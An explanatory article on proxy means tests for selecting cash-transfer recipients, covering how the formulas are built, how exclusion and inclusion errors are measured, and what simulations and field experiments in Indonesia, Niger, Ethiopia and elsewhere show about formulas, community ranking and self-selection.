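# Proxy means tests, predictive targeting and universal cash transfers: who is missed, what it costs, and what better models change

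## How a proxy means test works and how its errors are counted

A proxy means test is a formula that predicts a household's standard of living from traits an official can easily check, such as the roof material, the number of children or whether there is a refrigerator. Governments use these predictions to decide which households get a cash transfer, a state payment that doesn't depend on past contributions. The tests are common in low- and middle-income countries, more than 120 of which run cash transfers for poor families, according to *Social Protection in the Developing World* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2022).

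The main alternative is a universal transfer, which goes to everyone, or to everyone in an age group, with no test of income or wealth. Economists, aid agencies and campaigners have argued for decades over which to use, and much of the argument is about how often the formula misclassifies households.

### Why governments cannot see incomes

In a rich country, a welfare office can run a means test by comparing the income an applicant states with payroll and tax records. Where most people farm, trade or take day work, such records hardly exist. Hanna and Olken (2018), in *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers*, report that 87.5 per cent of workers in Indonesia and 79 per cent in Peru earn too little to pay income tax. The records that do exist mostly cover people with formal jobs, who are seldom the poorest.

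Stated income is an unreliable guide to who is poor, because applicants can gain by understating it. In *Proxy Means Tests for Targeting Social Programs*, the World Bank economists Grosh and Baker (1995) described several programmes that relied on it. In Belize, hospital clerks set fees by the earnings that patients reported, and nearly every patient was placed in the same low-income category. In Jamaica, a social worker visited food stamp applicants to check whether their homes grossly contradicted their stated income, but had no form to fill in and no rule for weighing the evidence. Even so, 56 per cent of the benefits reached the poorest 40 per cent of Jamaicans, who would have received 40 per cent if everyone had been given an equal amount.

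A government in this position can choose recipients in several other ways. It can pay by age, through a child grant or an old-age pension, which requires only proof of a birth date. Geographic selection limits a programme to poor districts or gives them more of the places. In community-based selection, residents meet and rank or name the poorest households among them. Public works schemes let applicants select themselves by paying a wage so low that people with better work stay away. Some countries in Eastern Europe and Central Asia add up the income that records confirm and estimate the rest.

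The proxy means test is one of the more common ways to select households for social assistance. In the World Bank book *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, Grosh, Leite and colleagues (2022) examined 1,985 programmes whose selection method was on record. About 40 per cent of them assessed households individually. Of these, 62 per cent used some form of means test, 31 per cent a proxy means test and 22 per cent community-based selection. Some programmes combined methods.

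### From survey to score

A proxy means test starts with a national household survey. Respondents' benefits don't depend on their answers, so they have little reason to lie. The sample is often between 2,000 and 10,000 households, according to *Targeting the Poorest* (Kidd and Wylde, 2011), a study for the Australian aid agency. Interviewers record what each household buys, grows and receives as gifts, and analysts add a value for the use of a home the family owns. They divide the total by the number of people in the household to get consumption per person, which most studies treat as the household's true standard of living. Grosh and Baker preferred consumption to income because people conceal it less, it includes home-grown food and it varies less over the year.

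The same survey records the household's visible traits. An analyst then fits a regression, usually of this form:

log(cᵢ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ᵢ + β₂x₂ᵢ + … + βₖxₖᵢ + εᵢ

Here cᵢ is consumption per person in household i, the x's are the traits, the β's are their weights, and εᵢ is the part the traits leave unexplained. The standard method, ordinary least squares, picks the weights that minimise the sum of the squared ε's. Analysts take the logarithm because consumption is very unevenly spread, with a long tail of rich households. The logarithm also makes the weights easy to read. For example, a weight of 0.10 on owning a refrigerator means that the formula predicts roughly 10 per cent more consumption for a household that has one. The refrigerator need not have made the family better off, because the formula only has to pick out the poor, and a trait that accompanies wealth serves as well as one that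 causes it.

The choice of traits is a compromise between accuracy and ease of checking. Grosh and Baker tried sets of traits on a Jamaican survey of about 4,000 households and compared them by R², the share of the variation in consumption that a formula accounts for. Location alone gave 0.11. Adding housing raised it to 0.21, then family characteristics to 0.36 and durable goods to 0.41, while a short list of the five strongest traits reached 0.34. Durable goods added little, and families can hide items such as radios before a social worker visits. Current formulas are longer. Hanna and Olken rebuilt Indonesia's with 82 variables and Peru's with 72, and got an R² between 0.53 and 0.66. They fitted each formula on half of the households and tested it on the other half (a held-out test), because a formula nearly always looks better on the data used to fit it.

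A trait can also mean different things in different places. Owning livestock may be a sign of prosperity in the countryside, but a household in town without a cow is not necessarily poor. Most countries therefore fit separate formulas for different regions. Indonesia, which pooled several years of large surveys, has fitted about 500, one for each district.

Enumerators then give a short questionnaire, usually covering 10 to 30 traits, to far more households than the survey covered. In some countries they go door to door, and in others they interview only people who apply. The answers go into a social registry, a government database used to select recipients for one or more programmes. A computer multiplies each answer by its weight and adds up the results to get the household's score.

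Officials then set a cut-off. They can pay every household whose predicted consumption falls below a fixed line, such as the poverty line, or set a targeting quota, which is the share of all households that the programme selects, and fill it with the households that have the lowest predictions. In a least-squares regression, the variance of the predictions equals R² times the variance of the real values, so a weak formula predicts close to the average for nearly everybody. With a fixed line, such a formula can select no one, whereas a quota still selects some households. In Jamaica, 30 per cent of people lived below the poverty line, but Grosh and Baker's location-only formula identified no one as poor because average consumption in every area was above the line.

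Most programmes pay every selected household the same amount. Hanna and Olken point out that if the cut-off rises until it includes everyone, the targeted programme becomes universal.

Scores go out of date, so Indonesia and Peru have repeated their registration surveys about every three years. The formula also goes out of date, because the link between traits and consumption shifts as a country changes. Grosh and colleagues advise governments to re-examine the formula after two or three years or whenever a new national survey comes out.

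### Chile's scorecard and what followed

The method comes from Chile. Larrañaga (2005) recounts in *Focalización De Programas En Chile* that the government set up local social assistance committees in 1979 and a year later gave them a common form, the Ficha CAS, for finding the neediest families. The first version was a sheet of paper covering fourteen variables. According to Grosh and Baker, a social worker visited the home and wrote down points for each answer. A family that cooked with gas or electricity got 4 points, one that used coal or paraffin got 2, and one that burned wood got none. The social worker added up the points and could tell the family on the spot whether it qualified. Totals ran from 3 to 133, and families with 50 or fewer formed the lowest group, about the poorest 5 per cent of the population.

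The weights in this early scorecard came from a statistical index of social and economic conditions in a nutrition survey, not from a prediction of consumption, and they overstated rural poverty. The form was also easy to manipulate. In 1987 Chile replaced it with a second version, which had 50 variables and computer-calculated scores that were valid for two years. By 1999 rising living standards had made some of the questions less useful for identifying poor households, and the government changed the weights again. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) notes that every version relied on what families declared about themselves, and that officials checked only part of this information against outside sources.

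Grosh and Baker's paper tested the idea on survey data from Jamaica, urban Bolivia and Lima, using a regression on consumption. They found that the formula left out many poor people but still reduced poverty more than an equal payment to everyone from the same budget. Later researchers have disputed and refined that comparison. Colombia had launched its system, SISBEN, in 1994, and Mexico followed in 1997 with the transfer programme PROGRESA. Peru, the Philippines, Pakistan and Egypt now have well-known versions. The Bretton Woods Project's *Beyond the World Bank* (2024), which is critical of the method, counts more than 50 countries with social registries, most of which use a proxy means test.

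### Exclusion error and inclusion error

Suppose a district has 1,000 households, of which 200 are poor. A programme selects 200 households, and 100 of them are poor. It has missed 100 of the 200 poor households, so its exclusion error, the share of intended households it leaves out, is 50 per cent. The other 100 recipients are not poor, so its inclusion error, the share of recipients outside the intended group, is also 50 per cent.

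The two figures match because the number of places equals the number of poor households. Each place that goes to a better-off family is then a place that a poor family does not get. Change the number of places and the errors part company, as they do here for a fixed monthly budget of 10,000:

| Households selected | Poor households reached | Exclusion error | Inclusion error | Payment to each household |
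|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| 400 | 160 | 20% | 60% | 25 |
| 100, chosen perfectly | 100 | 50% | 0% | 100 |
| all 1,000 | 200 | 0% | 80% | 10 |

With 400 places, the programme finds most of the poor but sends more of its money to households that are not poor. With 100 places, it would miss half of the poor even if it chose only poor households. A universal transfer misses nobody, but each household gets a fifth of what it would get if the same budget were shared among 200. The error rates do not show whether a small payment to all the poor does more good than a larger one to some of them. As a benchmark for these rates, a lottery for 200 places would reach 40 poor households on average, which makes both errors 80 per cent.

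Kidd and Wylde note that some authors use "inclusion error" for the share of ineligible people who receive the benefit. By that definition, the inclusion error in the first row of the table is 12.5 per cent instead of 50, because 100 of the 800 households that are not poor receive the benefit. Grosh and Baker used "undercoverage" for exclusion error and "leakage" for inclusion error, as defined here.

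The choice of target group can change the error rates just as much. Grosh and colleagues show this with a 2004 survey covering Bolsa Escola, a Brazilian payment to low-income families with children aged 7 to 14. Measured against all households under the poverty line, the programme had an exclusion error of 74 per cent and an inclusion error of 25 per cent. Measured against the families eligible under its own rules, the same payments had an exclusion error of 51 per cent and an inclusion error of 41 per cent.

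*Measurement and Interpretation*, part of the same World Bank book, raises a further objection to counting errors at all. A yes-or-no count treats a mix-up between households at the 19th and 21st centiles as just as bad as one between the 5th and the 60th, though mix-ups near the cut-off are more frequent and matter much less. It recommends looking instead at who gets paid along the whole distribution. That is sensible for judging a programme's effect on poverty, but a family wrongly excluded at the 19th centile still loses the entire payment.

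### Four sources of exclusion

The simplest reason a poor household gets nothing is that the programme has too few places. If a programme covers a smaller share of the population than the share who are poor, it must leave out some poor households. *Measurement and Interpretation* gives figures published in 2018 for three African countries. In Ethiopia, 34 per cent of people were poor and social assistance covered 8 per cent. The figures were 34 and 6 per cent in Kenya, and 47 and 13 per cent in Tanzania. Even with perfect selection, at least 76 per cent of poor people in Ethiopia, 82 per cent in Kenya and 72 per cent in Tanzania would have received nothing. Lowering these minimums would require more money, or smaller payments to more people.

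Other poor households never enter the registry, so the formula cannot score them. They may not have heard of the programme, may lack identity papers, or may live where no enumerator visited. When Chile tried to use the Ficha CAS for school lunches in the early 1980s, only about 55 per cent of pupils had a completed form.

Out-of-date data are a third source of error. A household that had two earners when the enumerator came may have one a year later, but it keeps its old score until the next survey round.

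The remaining errors are model errors, in which the answers are correct and current but the prediction is still wrong. Banerjee and colleagues give the example of a family that lives in a larger house than its income would suggest because it feels obliged to put up relatives. The bunching of predictions also tends to place the poorest households above their real level. Sudden losses often cause model error too. A breadwinner who loses a job still has the same roof and the same schooling, so a new interview may well produce the same score.

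The 100 poor families that the programme missed in the district of 1,000 households might include 30 that never registered, 20 whose answers were out of date and 50 that the formula misjudged. A better formula could then help at most those 50. Analysts who test a formula on survey data see only model error, because every household in a survey has just answered the questions.

Even model error depends on the survey used to measure it. Kidd and Wylde cite two Cambodian surveys in which measured consumption per person fell from 2,262 riels in 1993–94 to 1,799 in 1999, although the economy grew strongly in between. The way interviewers ask questions affects the answers, so a formula may appear to misclassify some households because the survey measured their consumption incorrectly.

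## Simulations on survey data: how many poor households the formula misses

Researchers can measure the formula's errors without running a programme, because a consumption survey records both each household's traits and its consumption. They fit the formula on some of the households and use it to predict consumption for the rest. They then select the households with the lowest predicted consumption, as a programme would, and count how many are among the poorest. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) lists studies of the formula's accuracy from Africa, Asia and Latin America.

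Many of these studies target as many households as they count as poor, so the exclusion and inclusion error rates are equal.

### Error rates in Africa and Asia

Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2018), in *A poor means test?*, ran simulations on surveys from nine African countries. The standard regression on log consumption helped keep better-off households out, but it also excluded many poor people, so the payments did less to reduce poverty.

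Some variants did better, including quantile regression. Ordinary least squares predicts the average consumption of households with a given set of traits. Quantile regression can instead predict a lower point, such as the level that only a fifth of those households fall below. In that case, it penalises predictions that are too high four times as heavily as predictions that are too low. This fits the formula to the part of the distribution where the poor are.

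Brown and colleagues also simulated two much simpler schemes, a basic income that paid everyone equally and a scorecard based only on a household's demographic make-up. Both reduced poverty about as much as the econometric formulas did. Even with a budget that could have eliminated poverty under perfect information, every method left the poverty rate at about three-quarters of its original level or higher. A formula concentrates the money on the households it selects, so some of them receive more than they need to reach the poverty line while the poor households it misses receive nothing.

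Hanna and Olken's comparison for Indonesia and Peru favoured targeting, as Grosh and Baker's had for Latin America and Jamaica. One reason the African results differ may be that consumption is harder to predict in those surveys. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025), which covers the same nine countries, reports that a regression's R² on held-out households ranged from 0.12 in Ethiopia to 0.50 in Burkina Faso, with a median of 0.41. A machine-learning model did no better overall. All nine of the regression's R² values were lower than those for Hanna and Olken's formulas.

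The error also depends heavily on the size of the programme. Kidd, Gelders and Bailey-Athias (2017), in *Exclusion by design*, simulated formulas for Bangladesh, Nepal, Pakistan, Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Uganda. The typical formula missed about 60 per cent of the target group with a quota of 10 per cent, and about 50 per cent with a quota of 20 per cent. The International Labour Organization published the paper, which argues for replacing the method with benefits for everyone at a given stage of life. Earlier simulations by Kidd and Wylde show the same decline for individual countries:

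| Share of the target group missed | 10% quota | 20% quota | 30% quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 61% | 46% | 35% |
| Pakistan | 67% | 50% | 42% |
| Indonesia | 71% | 55% | 43% |
| A lottery | 90% | 80% | 70% |

The World Bank's forecast for Pakistan in 2009 was an exclusion error of 88 per cent for a programme aimed at the poorest tenth. Kidd and Wylde consider that figure mistaken and put the error at 67 per cent.

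Defenders of the method reply that most of the wrongly included households are only slightly better off than the target group. Kidd and colleagues tested this with a Rwandan formula that had a high R² of 0.60 and a quota of 20 per cent. About 75 per cent of the selected households were in the poorest 40 per cent, but the programme left out 63 per cent of the poorest 40 per cent. The quota alone would exclude 50 per cent of them, and the formula's errors add the other 13 percentage points.

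Kidd and colleagues tested each formula on the same survey that had supplied its weights, so the errors they report are probably too low, though the understatement seems to be small. Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023), in *Moving targets*, held back a quarter of the households in surveys from Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Peru, Tanzania and Uganda for testing, and repeated this with 100 random splits. With a quota of 30 per cent, the average error was 37 per cent, which is within the range for that quota in the table above.

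### Why the errors are so large

Errors of this size follow from the loose connection between a household's visible traits and its consumption. The correlation between score and consumption, which for a least-squares formula is the square root of R², measures how loose the connection is. Suppose that the score and the logarithm of consumption are jointly normal, meaning roughly that each follows a bell curve and that a plot of one against the other forms an oval cloud. The correlation and the quota then determine the error completely. For a programme that seeks the poorest 20 per cent with a quota of 20 per cent, the figures are:

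| Correlation between score and consumption | R² | Poor households missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 0 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | about 56% |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | about 47% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | about 35% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | about 25% |

The share of poor households missed falls slowly as R² rises. A formula with an R² of 0.64, near the top of the published range, would still miss a third of the poor, and cutting that to a quarter would require an R² of 0.8. Ethiopia's R² of 0.12 implies that its formula would miss about 65 per cent. The calculation also reproduces the fall in error as the quota grows. At a correlation of 0.65, a programme misses about 57 per cent of the poorest tenth with a 10 per cent quota, and about 40 per cent of the poorest three-tenths with a 30 per cent quota.

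Errors are somewhat higher in real survey data than the bell curve implies. Kidd and Wylde's formulas had an R² of 0.56 in Bangladesh and 0.37 in Indonesia. With a 20 per cent quota, the bell curve gives errors of about 40 and 50 per cent for these values, but the simulated errors were 46 and 55 per cent. Their graphs suggest that this is because the poorest households' scores hardly differ from one another, so the formula is least accurate at ranking the households that matter most to the programme.

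### Why the poorest look richer than they are

A least-squares formula predicts that each household consumes the average for all households with the same traits. Suppose two families each have a tin roof, four children and no refrigerator, but in one the father is ill and can't work. The formula makes the same prediction for both, which is too high for the family with the sick father and too low for the other. The poorest households are disproportionately like the family with the sick father, because few families become that poor without some misfortune that their traits don't reflect. Similarly, most of the richest have had some advantage that their traits don't reflect. On average, then, the formula overstates the consumption of the poorest and understates that of the richest.

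In the jointly normal case, R² determines the size of this pull toward the mean. A household whose log consumption is d below the average gets a prediction that is, on average, R² × d below it. With an R² of 0.5, a household two standard deviations below the average is predicted, on average, to be only one standard deviation below.

Under a quota, pulling every household's prediction towards the average by the same proportion would do no harm, because the households would stay in the same order. The harm comes from misfortunes the formula cannot detect, which put households in the wrong order. With a fixed line, the pull also reduces the number of households that qualify. Suppose the programme pays every household with predicted consumption below the 20th centile of actual consumption, and the correlation between the two is 0.65. Only about 10 per cent of households would qualify. The programme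 would miss about 68 per cent of the poor, and about 35 per cent of its recipients would not be poor. Brown and colleagues described the same kind of imbalance, in which the formula screens out the non-poor but also excludes many of the poor. A quota of 20 per cent would lower the exclusion error to 47 per cent and raise the inclusion error to the same figure.

Assets make the problem worse because they often reflect past income. In Zambia, Kidd and colleagues met a couple in their eighties who looked after a disabled son of about 60 and had almost no income. The formula had rejected them, almost certainly because they still lived in the house they had built while working, which had brick walls, a tiled roof and a concrete floor.

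### When the survey itself is wrong

All these error rates are calculated as if the survey measured consumption correctly. Random mistakes, such as a forgotten purchase, make a formula look worse than it is. Systematic mistakes are harder to detect, since the formula reproduces them.

In Tanzania in 2007 and 2008, researchers randomly assigned about 4,000 households to eight different consumption questionnaires. Some households kept diaries of what they consumed, and others had to remember it. Gazeaud (2020) used the experiment to study how errors in reported consumption affect proxy means tests. Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann (2023), in *Predicting social assistance beneficiaries*, fitted one formula to the diary data and another to the remembered figures, and tested both on the same 300 diary households, 39 per cent of which were poor.

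The diary formula classified 39 per cent of the households as poor, and the recall formula 53 per cent. The recall formula missed 21 per cent of poor households, against 36 per cent for the diary formula, but 42 per cent of the households it selected were not poor, against 36 per cent for the diary formula. Because it selected more households, each would have received about a quarter less from a fixed budget.

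Recall surveys also put small households at a disadvantage. In a large family, the person answering doesn't know everything the others have eaten or bought, so the survey understates the family's consumption. A formula fitted on those answers treats large households as poorer than they are, and ranks a small household with the same true consumption behind them for benefits. Machine-learning researchers call this label bias, a systematic error in the quantity a model is supposed to predict. An analyst with only a recall survey could not find it by testing the formula on held-out households, because their answers would contain the same error.

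Dietrich and colleagues replaced the simple count of errors with a measure that gives more weight to poorer households. A payment to a household with consumption y counts in proportion to (z/y)^ρ, where z is the poverty line and ρ expresses how much a society cares about inequality. If ρ is 1, a payment to a household at half the poverty line counts twice as much as one to a household exactly at the line. If ρ is 0, all payments count equally. Using the recall formula instead of the diary formula increased the loss relative to perfect selection by up to 5 percentage points. The increase was about 8 points for smaller households and less than 3 for larger ones.

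Much of this loss comes from the smaller payments. A programme with a quota would avoid that part because it fixes the number of recipients in advance, but the bias against small households would remain because it changes their place in the ranking.

The season of the survey has a similar effect. A Malawian survey of 11,280 households in 2004 and 2005 covered both the lean months and the harvest. Dietrich and colleagues fitted a formula to the lean-season interviews and applied it to households interviewed at harvest. It classified 76 per cent of them as poor, when 60 per cent were. Poverty in Malawi rises more sharply among small households in the lean season, and they again bore most of the loss.

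Even with accurate answers, analysts have to decide how to compare families of different sizes. Most divide consumption by the number of people, but some count a child as half an adult, since children need less. Kidd and Wylde ran their simulations both ways and found that the overall error rates barely changed, while the list of selected households differed considerably. In the simulation of a Bangladeshi programme for the poorest 5 per cent, both methods selected the same 20 per cent of the target group and missed the same 67 per cent. Selection of the remaining 13 per cent depended on how the analyst counted children. Analysts also have to decide how to treat missing answers. Many households in the Sri Lankan survey had blanks for questions about possessions. Reading a blank as "does not own one" left 5,619 households for the regression, while dropping every household with a blank left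 344.

### How quickly a formula ages

Aiken and colleagues measured how much accuracy a programme loses as its formula and registry go out of date, using surveys that revisited the same households over five to eleven years between 2008 and 2019. They fitted a formula to one round, scored each household from its answers in that round, and compared the ranking by score with consumption in a later round.

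With a quota of 30 per cent, the error rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points for each year that neither the formula nor the answers were updated, or about 8.5 points after five years. In practice, updates tend to come every five to eight years, even where the official schedule is every two or three. The annual increase varied a lot between countries, from 0.8 points in Tanzania to 3.9 in Uganda, though the Tanzanian sample had only 424 households.

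Aiken and colleagues then estimated the effects of an old formula and old household answers separately. Old answers added about 1.85 points of error a year and an old formula about 0.65, though the two effects partly overlap and can't be added together. The difference makes sense under a quota, where only the order of households counts. If a whole country becomes richer, an old formula will underestimate how well off nearly everyone is, but the order may hardly change. A household whose circumstances have changed since its last interview, however, may be ranked wrongly even if the formula is up to date. By this estimate, a government that refits its formula on a new national survey but does not update its social registry fixes the smaller part of the problem. Aiken and colleagues conclude that most programmes should update both the formula and the answers every one to three years.

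Other estimates differ. Brown and colleagues found that the error rose by 7 to 9 points a year. Aiken and colleagues consider that figure hard to compare with their own because the formula was first tested on the same households used to set its weights, which makes the first year's fall in accuracy look steeper. Studies in Bolivia and Sri Lanka found little decay over one to three years. The estimate closest to Aiken and colleagues' comes from Burkina Faso, where Hillebrecht and colleagues measured a rise of about 2 points a year. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) reports that the formula in that study at first identified the poor better than the villagers' own selection did, but did worse after one year. The villagers had given weight to characteristics that predicted future poverty, without being asked to.

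Much of the decay reflects real movement in and out of poverty. Kidd and colleagues followed Ugandan households that a formula had correctly selected in 2011 as among the poorest 20 per cent. Two years later, only 55 per cent of them would have been correctly selected again, and about 38 per cent were no longer in the poorest 20 per cent. Some of the measured movement is probably reporting error, because a household that mistakenly reported unusually low consumption in one round will tend to report a more normal figure in the next.

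### Households that are not in the data

Simulations on survey data assume that the programme has information on every household and that every answer is truthful. *Predicting Poverty* (2025) points out that they also assume, usually implicitly, that recipients are drawn at random from the population the survey covered. Household surveys tend to miss some of the very poor, so a programme may apply the formula to people unlike anyone in the data used to set its weights.

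Registration is much less complete than a simulation assumes. Kidd and colleagues report that enumerators for Pakistan's main cash transfer interviewed 85 per cent of households, and that an Indonesian registration survey covered 40 per cent. The answers are less reliable too. Many Zambians whom Kidd and colleagues spoke to already knew that admitting to a television would reduce their chance of a transfer. Enumerators also make mistakes or have sympathies of their own. The Indonesian research institute SMERU checked the forms from the country's 2011 registration survey and found that 14.7 per cent of the entries were wrong, and more than 37 per cent in one area. In Cambodia, the World Bank sent independent enumerators to households that local enumerators had already scored, and found that the local enumerators had made more than 90 per cent of the households look poorer.

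Some households never reach an interview. In urban Mexico, around 25 per cent of the households eligible for Progresa had not heard of the programme, and a further 14 per cent did not know where to register. Families with a car were more likely to be accepted, presumably because they could get to the registration centre more easily.

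## Field experiments: formula, community choice and self-selection compared

A simulation tests only the formula. It can't show whether villagers would choose better, whether people would accept the result, or who would apply if a programme required it. To find out, researchers have worked with governments to randomly assign selection methods to villages. The groups of villages are then alike on average, so a consistent difference in the results comes from the method.

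### The formula against the villagers in Indonesia

The Indonesian government had a practical reason to try this. When it paid out emergency cash in 2008, villagers protested about the recipient lists, and more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part.

For *Targeting the Poor* (2012), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues ran an experiment with the national statistics office in 640 villages across three provinces. They picked one neighbourhood in each village, averaging 54 households. Every selected household got a single payment of 30,000 rupiah, about $3, slightly more than a labourer's daily wage. They fixed the number of places in advance so that about 30 per cent of households would receive the money.

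In 209 neighbourhoods, enumerators went door to door recording 49 traits, and a proxy means test with an average R² of 0.48 determined the recipients. In another 214, residents ranked households from poorest to most well-off at a meeting. A facilitator began by asking which of two households was better off, placed their name cards in order along a string, and continued until every household was ranked. The meetings took 1.7 hours on average, and 45 per cent of households attended. The other 217 neighbourhoods used a hybrid method. Residents ranked every household, enumerators visited one and a half times as many households as there were places, starting from the poorest, and the formula determined which of these became recipients.

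Before the targeting began, a survey firm measured the consumption of 5,756 households without mentioning a programme. Judged against a poverty line of about $2 a day, adjusted for local prices, the formula misclassified 30 per cent of households, either by paying those above the line or by excluding those below it. The community meetings and the hybrid each misclassified about 33 per cent. The difference is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and it is small compared with the improvement all three methods made over a lottery for the same places, which would have misclassified about 44 per cent.

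All the methods missed many poor households. The formula left out 52 per cent of them, compared with 43 per cent in Kidd and Wylde's simulation of an Indonesian programme with a similar quota. A shortage of places explains part of the difference, because 35 per cent of the surveyed households were below the poverty line. Errors in the consumption survey and in the enumerators' records probably explain some of the rest.

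Most of the formula's advantage came from households near the cut-off. The meetings were 6.7 percentage points more likely than the formula to give a place to a household in the lower half of the non-poor. They did as well as the formula among the very poor, and their recipients had about the same average consumption as the formula's. In a simulation of a larger programme paying 100,000 rupiah a month, the poverty rate fell from 33.9 per cent to 31.5 per cent with the formula and to 32.0 per cent with either of the other methods. The difference between the methods could easily be due to chance.

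Fixing the number of places in each neighbourhood reduced the formula's advantage over the meetings. The formula's scores can be compared across neighbourhoods, whereas a meeting can only rank households within its own. Alatas and colleagues calculate that the formula's lead would have been 6 points instead of 3 if it had used comparisons across neighbourhoods.

Residents much preferred the meetings. The researchers posted the list of recipients in each neighbourhood and left a box for anonymous complaints. The boxes collected an average of 1.7 complaints where the formula had chosen recipients and 0.6 where residents had. Among neighbourhood heads, 57 per cent considered the formula an appropriate method, against 94 per cent for the meetings. In Central Java, where interviewers also returned to ordinary households, residents wanted to add an average of 1.5 households to the formula's list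 and 0.9 to the community's. Neighbourhood heads were more satisfied with the hybrid than with the formula, but there was no clear difference in satisfaction among ordinary residents.

Community ranking was also cheaper, at $65 a village against $146 for the formula, or $110 against $153 once the residents' time is included.

### What villagers mean by poor

The researchers tested whether the meetings did worse on consumption because local leaders steered the money to their families. They had the neighbourhood head invite no more than seven people to each of half the meetings and opened the other half to everyone. The error rate was the same in both. Leaders and their relatives were about 7 points less likely to get the money when the community chose than when the formula did. Satisfaction didn't differ between the open and the restricted meetings either, so residents were not simply pleased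 at having taken part.

Tiredness explains a small part of the residents' errors. Facilitators drew the household cards in random order, and the first household to be ranked was 5.6 percentage points less likely to be misclassified than the last, though this estimate is imprecise. At the start of a meeting, residents did slightly better than the formula.

The main explanation is that villagers were ranking something other than consumption. In the earlier survey, households had privately ranked their neighbours and placed themselves on a six-step ladder from poorest to richest. Alatas and colleagues compared the order that each method produced with these rankings, using a correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

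| Standard of comparison | Formula | Community | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Neighbourhood head's private ranking | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Households' own rating of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The formula did better only by the government's standard. Villagers' rankings helped to predict consumption even after the researchers controlled for every trait in the formula, so villagers knew something about consumption that the formula did not capture. But they also considered a household's ability to earn, for instance ranking widowed households as poorer than others with the same consumption. Some of the choices counted as community errors in a survey are therefore disagreements about who should get the money.

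### Community choice in Niger and Ethiopia

The Indonesian result did not hold in Niger. Premand and Schnitzer (2021), in *Efficiency, Legitimacy, and Impacts of Targeting Methods*, used a national programme that paid about $17 a month for two years to roughly 40 per cent of households in each participating village. They randomly assigned 318 villages to a proxy means test that predicted consumption, a formula that predicted temporary food shortage, or community selection. For community selection, villagers elected three five-person committees, one of leaders, one of women who were not leaders, and one mixed. Each committee sorted households by their ability to meet basic needs, and the programme averaged the three results.

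Of the households that the proxy means test selected, 93 per cent were below the national poverty line, compared with 85 per cent of those that the committees selected. Since 85 per cent of all the households surveyed were poor, the committees did no better on this measure than random selection would have. The committees' recipients owned fewer animals and other assets than the households the committees passed over, but consumed about as much per person. The formula's recipients consumed 13 per cent less than the committees' recipients. The formula also matched local opinion nearly as well as the committees did. Neighbours considered 59 per cent of its recipients very poor, compared with 62 per cent of the committees' recipients.

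A few months after payments began, four in five households said they were very satisfied with the selection, whatever the method. Nearly all recipients were satisfied, so the opinions of those left out are more revealing. In the community villages, 65 per cent of those left out wanted the programme to use the same method again. The figure was about 9 points higher in the proxy means test villages and 14 points higher in the food formula villages. But people left out by the proxy means test were more likely than those left out by the committees to say that the selection had included a household that wasn't poor. Those left out by the committees seem to have objected more to the procedure than to the choices.

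After Premand and Schnitzer adjusted for living standards, committee members' households were still 12 percentage points more likely than others to be selected. Almost half of the respondents thought committee members tried to benefit themselves. Each committee also tended to miss households that few people knew, but averaging the three committees' rankings corrected this.

The size of the payments may explain part of the contrast with Indonesia, since a place in Niger's programme was worth about $410 over two years, compared with $3 in the Indonesian experiment. Alatas and colleagues argue that $3 was not trivial, because more than 20 Indonesians died in a crush in 2008 when a wealthy man offered that sum as charity. The Indonesian meetings were also open to more people, and ranking households by hanging cards on a string in front of neighbours is harder to manipulate than a decision made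 by five people.

Premand and Schnitzer also tested whether the targeting method changed the programme's effects. Recipients chosen by the proxy means test built up larger food stocks than those chosen by committees, by the equivalent of 0.7 months of food, or 20 per cent. After a year, their poverty rate had also fallen by about 7 percentage points more, though this difference is significant only at the 10 per cent level. They found no clear difference in consumption, hunger or diet. The comparison was less fair to the food formula, which predicted shortages in the lean season, because the survey took place around the harvest.

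More recent evidence from Ethiopia is more favourable to local choice. *Who gets what?* (2026), from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), summarises an experiment in 180 communities in which researchers varied the budget and the rules that local leaders had to follow. Leaders with more discretion reached poorer households and more households affected by conflict, which fixed criteria were more likely to miss.

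When the researchers cut the budget, the leaders kept most households on the list and made each payment smaller, which in effect moved the programme towards a universal transfer. Under a national quota, a smaller budget would instead mean fewer recipients, each paid in full. If local leaders share out the money after the official selection, a programme can have a low recorded error rate while its intended recipients get much less than planned.

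### Making people apply

A programme can also let people decide whether to apply. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues tested this in 400 Indonesian villages during the expansion of PKH, a programme for the poorest families with children (*Self-Targeting*, 2014; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2016). PKH paid about $130 a year for six years and targeted roughly the poorest 5 per cent.

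In half of the villages, the statistics office followed its usual procedure. Enumerators started from a 2008 survey list, added families that they or village leaders considered poor, and interviewed about 35 per cent of households at home. The programme enrolled those whose predicted consumption was low enough. In the other half, people had to travel to a registration point, queue and answer the same questions there. Enumerators then visited most of those who passed to check their answers, and about a third of the households they visited failed this second test.

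Applying cost the average household about $1.70 in fares, travel time and waiting. The share that applied fell steeply with consumption:

| Position in the distribution of consumption | Share of households that applied |
|---|---|
| 5th centile | 61% |
| 50th centile | 39% |
| 75th centile | 21% |
| 95th centile | 10% |

Recipients in the application villages consumed 21 per cent less per person than those in the villages with the usual procedure. In the poorest 5 per cent, 16 per cent of households got the transfer where they had to apply and 7 per cent where the office came to them. In the richer half, the figures were 1 and 2.5 per cent. The first comparison is based on small samples of 73 and 86 recipients, but a later survey that added 745 recipients found a similar difference of 18 to 19 per cent.

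Requiring households to apply improved on the formula because it screened out some better-off families that the formula would have accepted. Some better-off families have few visible possessions and would pass an asset test if an enumerator visited. Many of them don't apply because they assume a programme for the very poor will turn them down. Alatas and colleagues estimate that about half of households judged their chances by their overall standard of living, and that the other half understood which traits counted.

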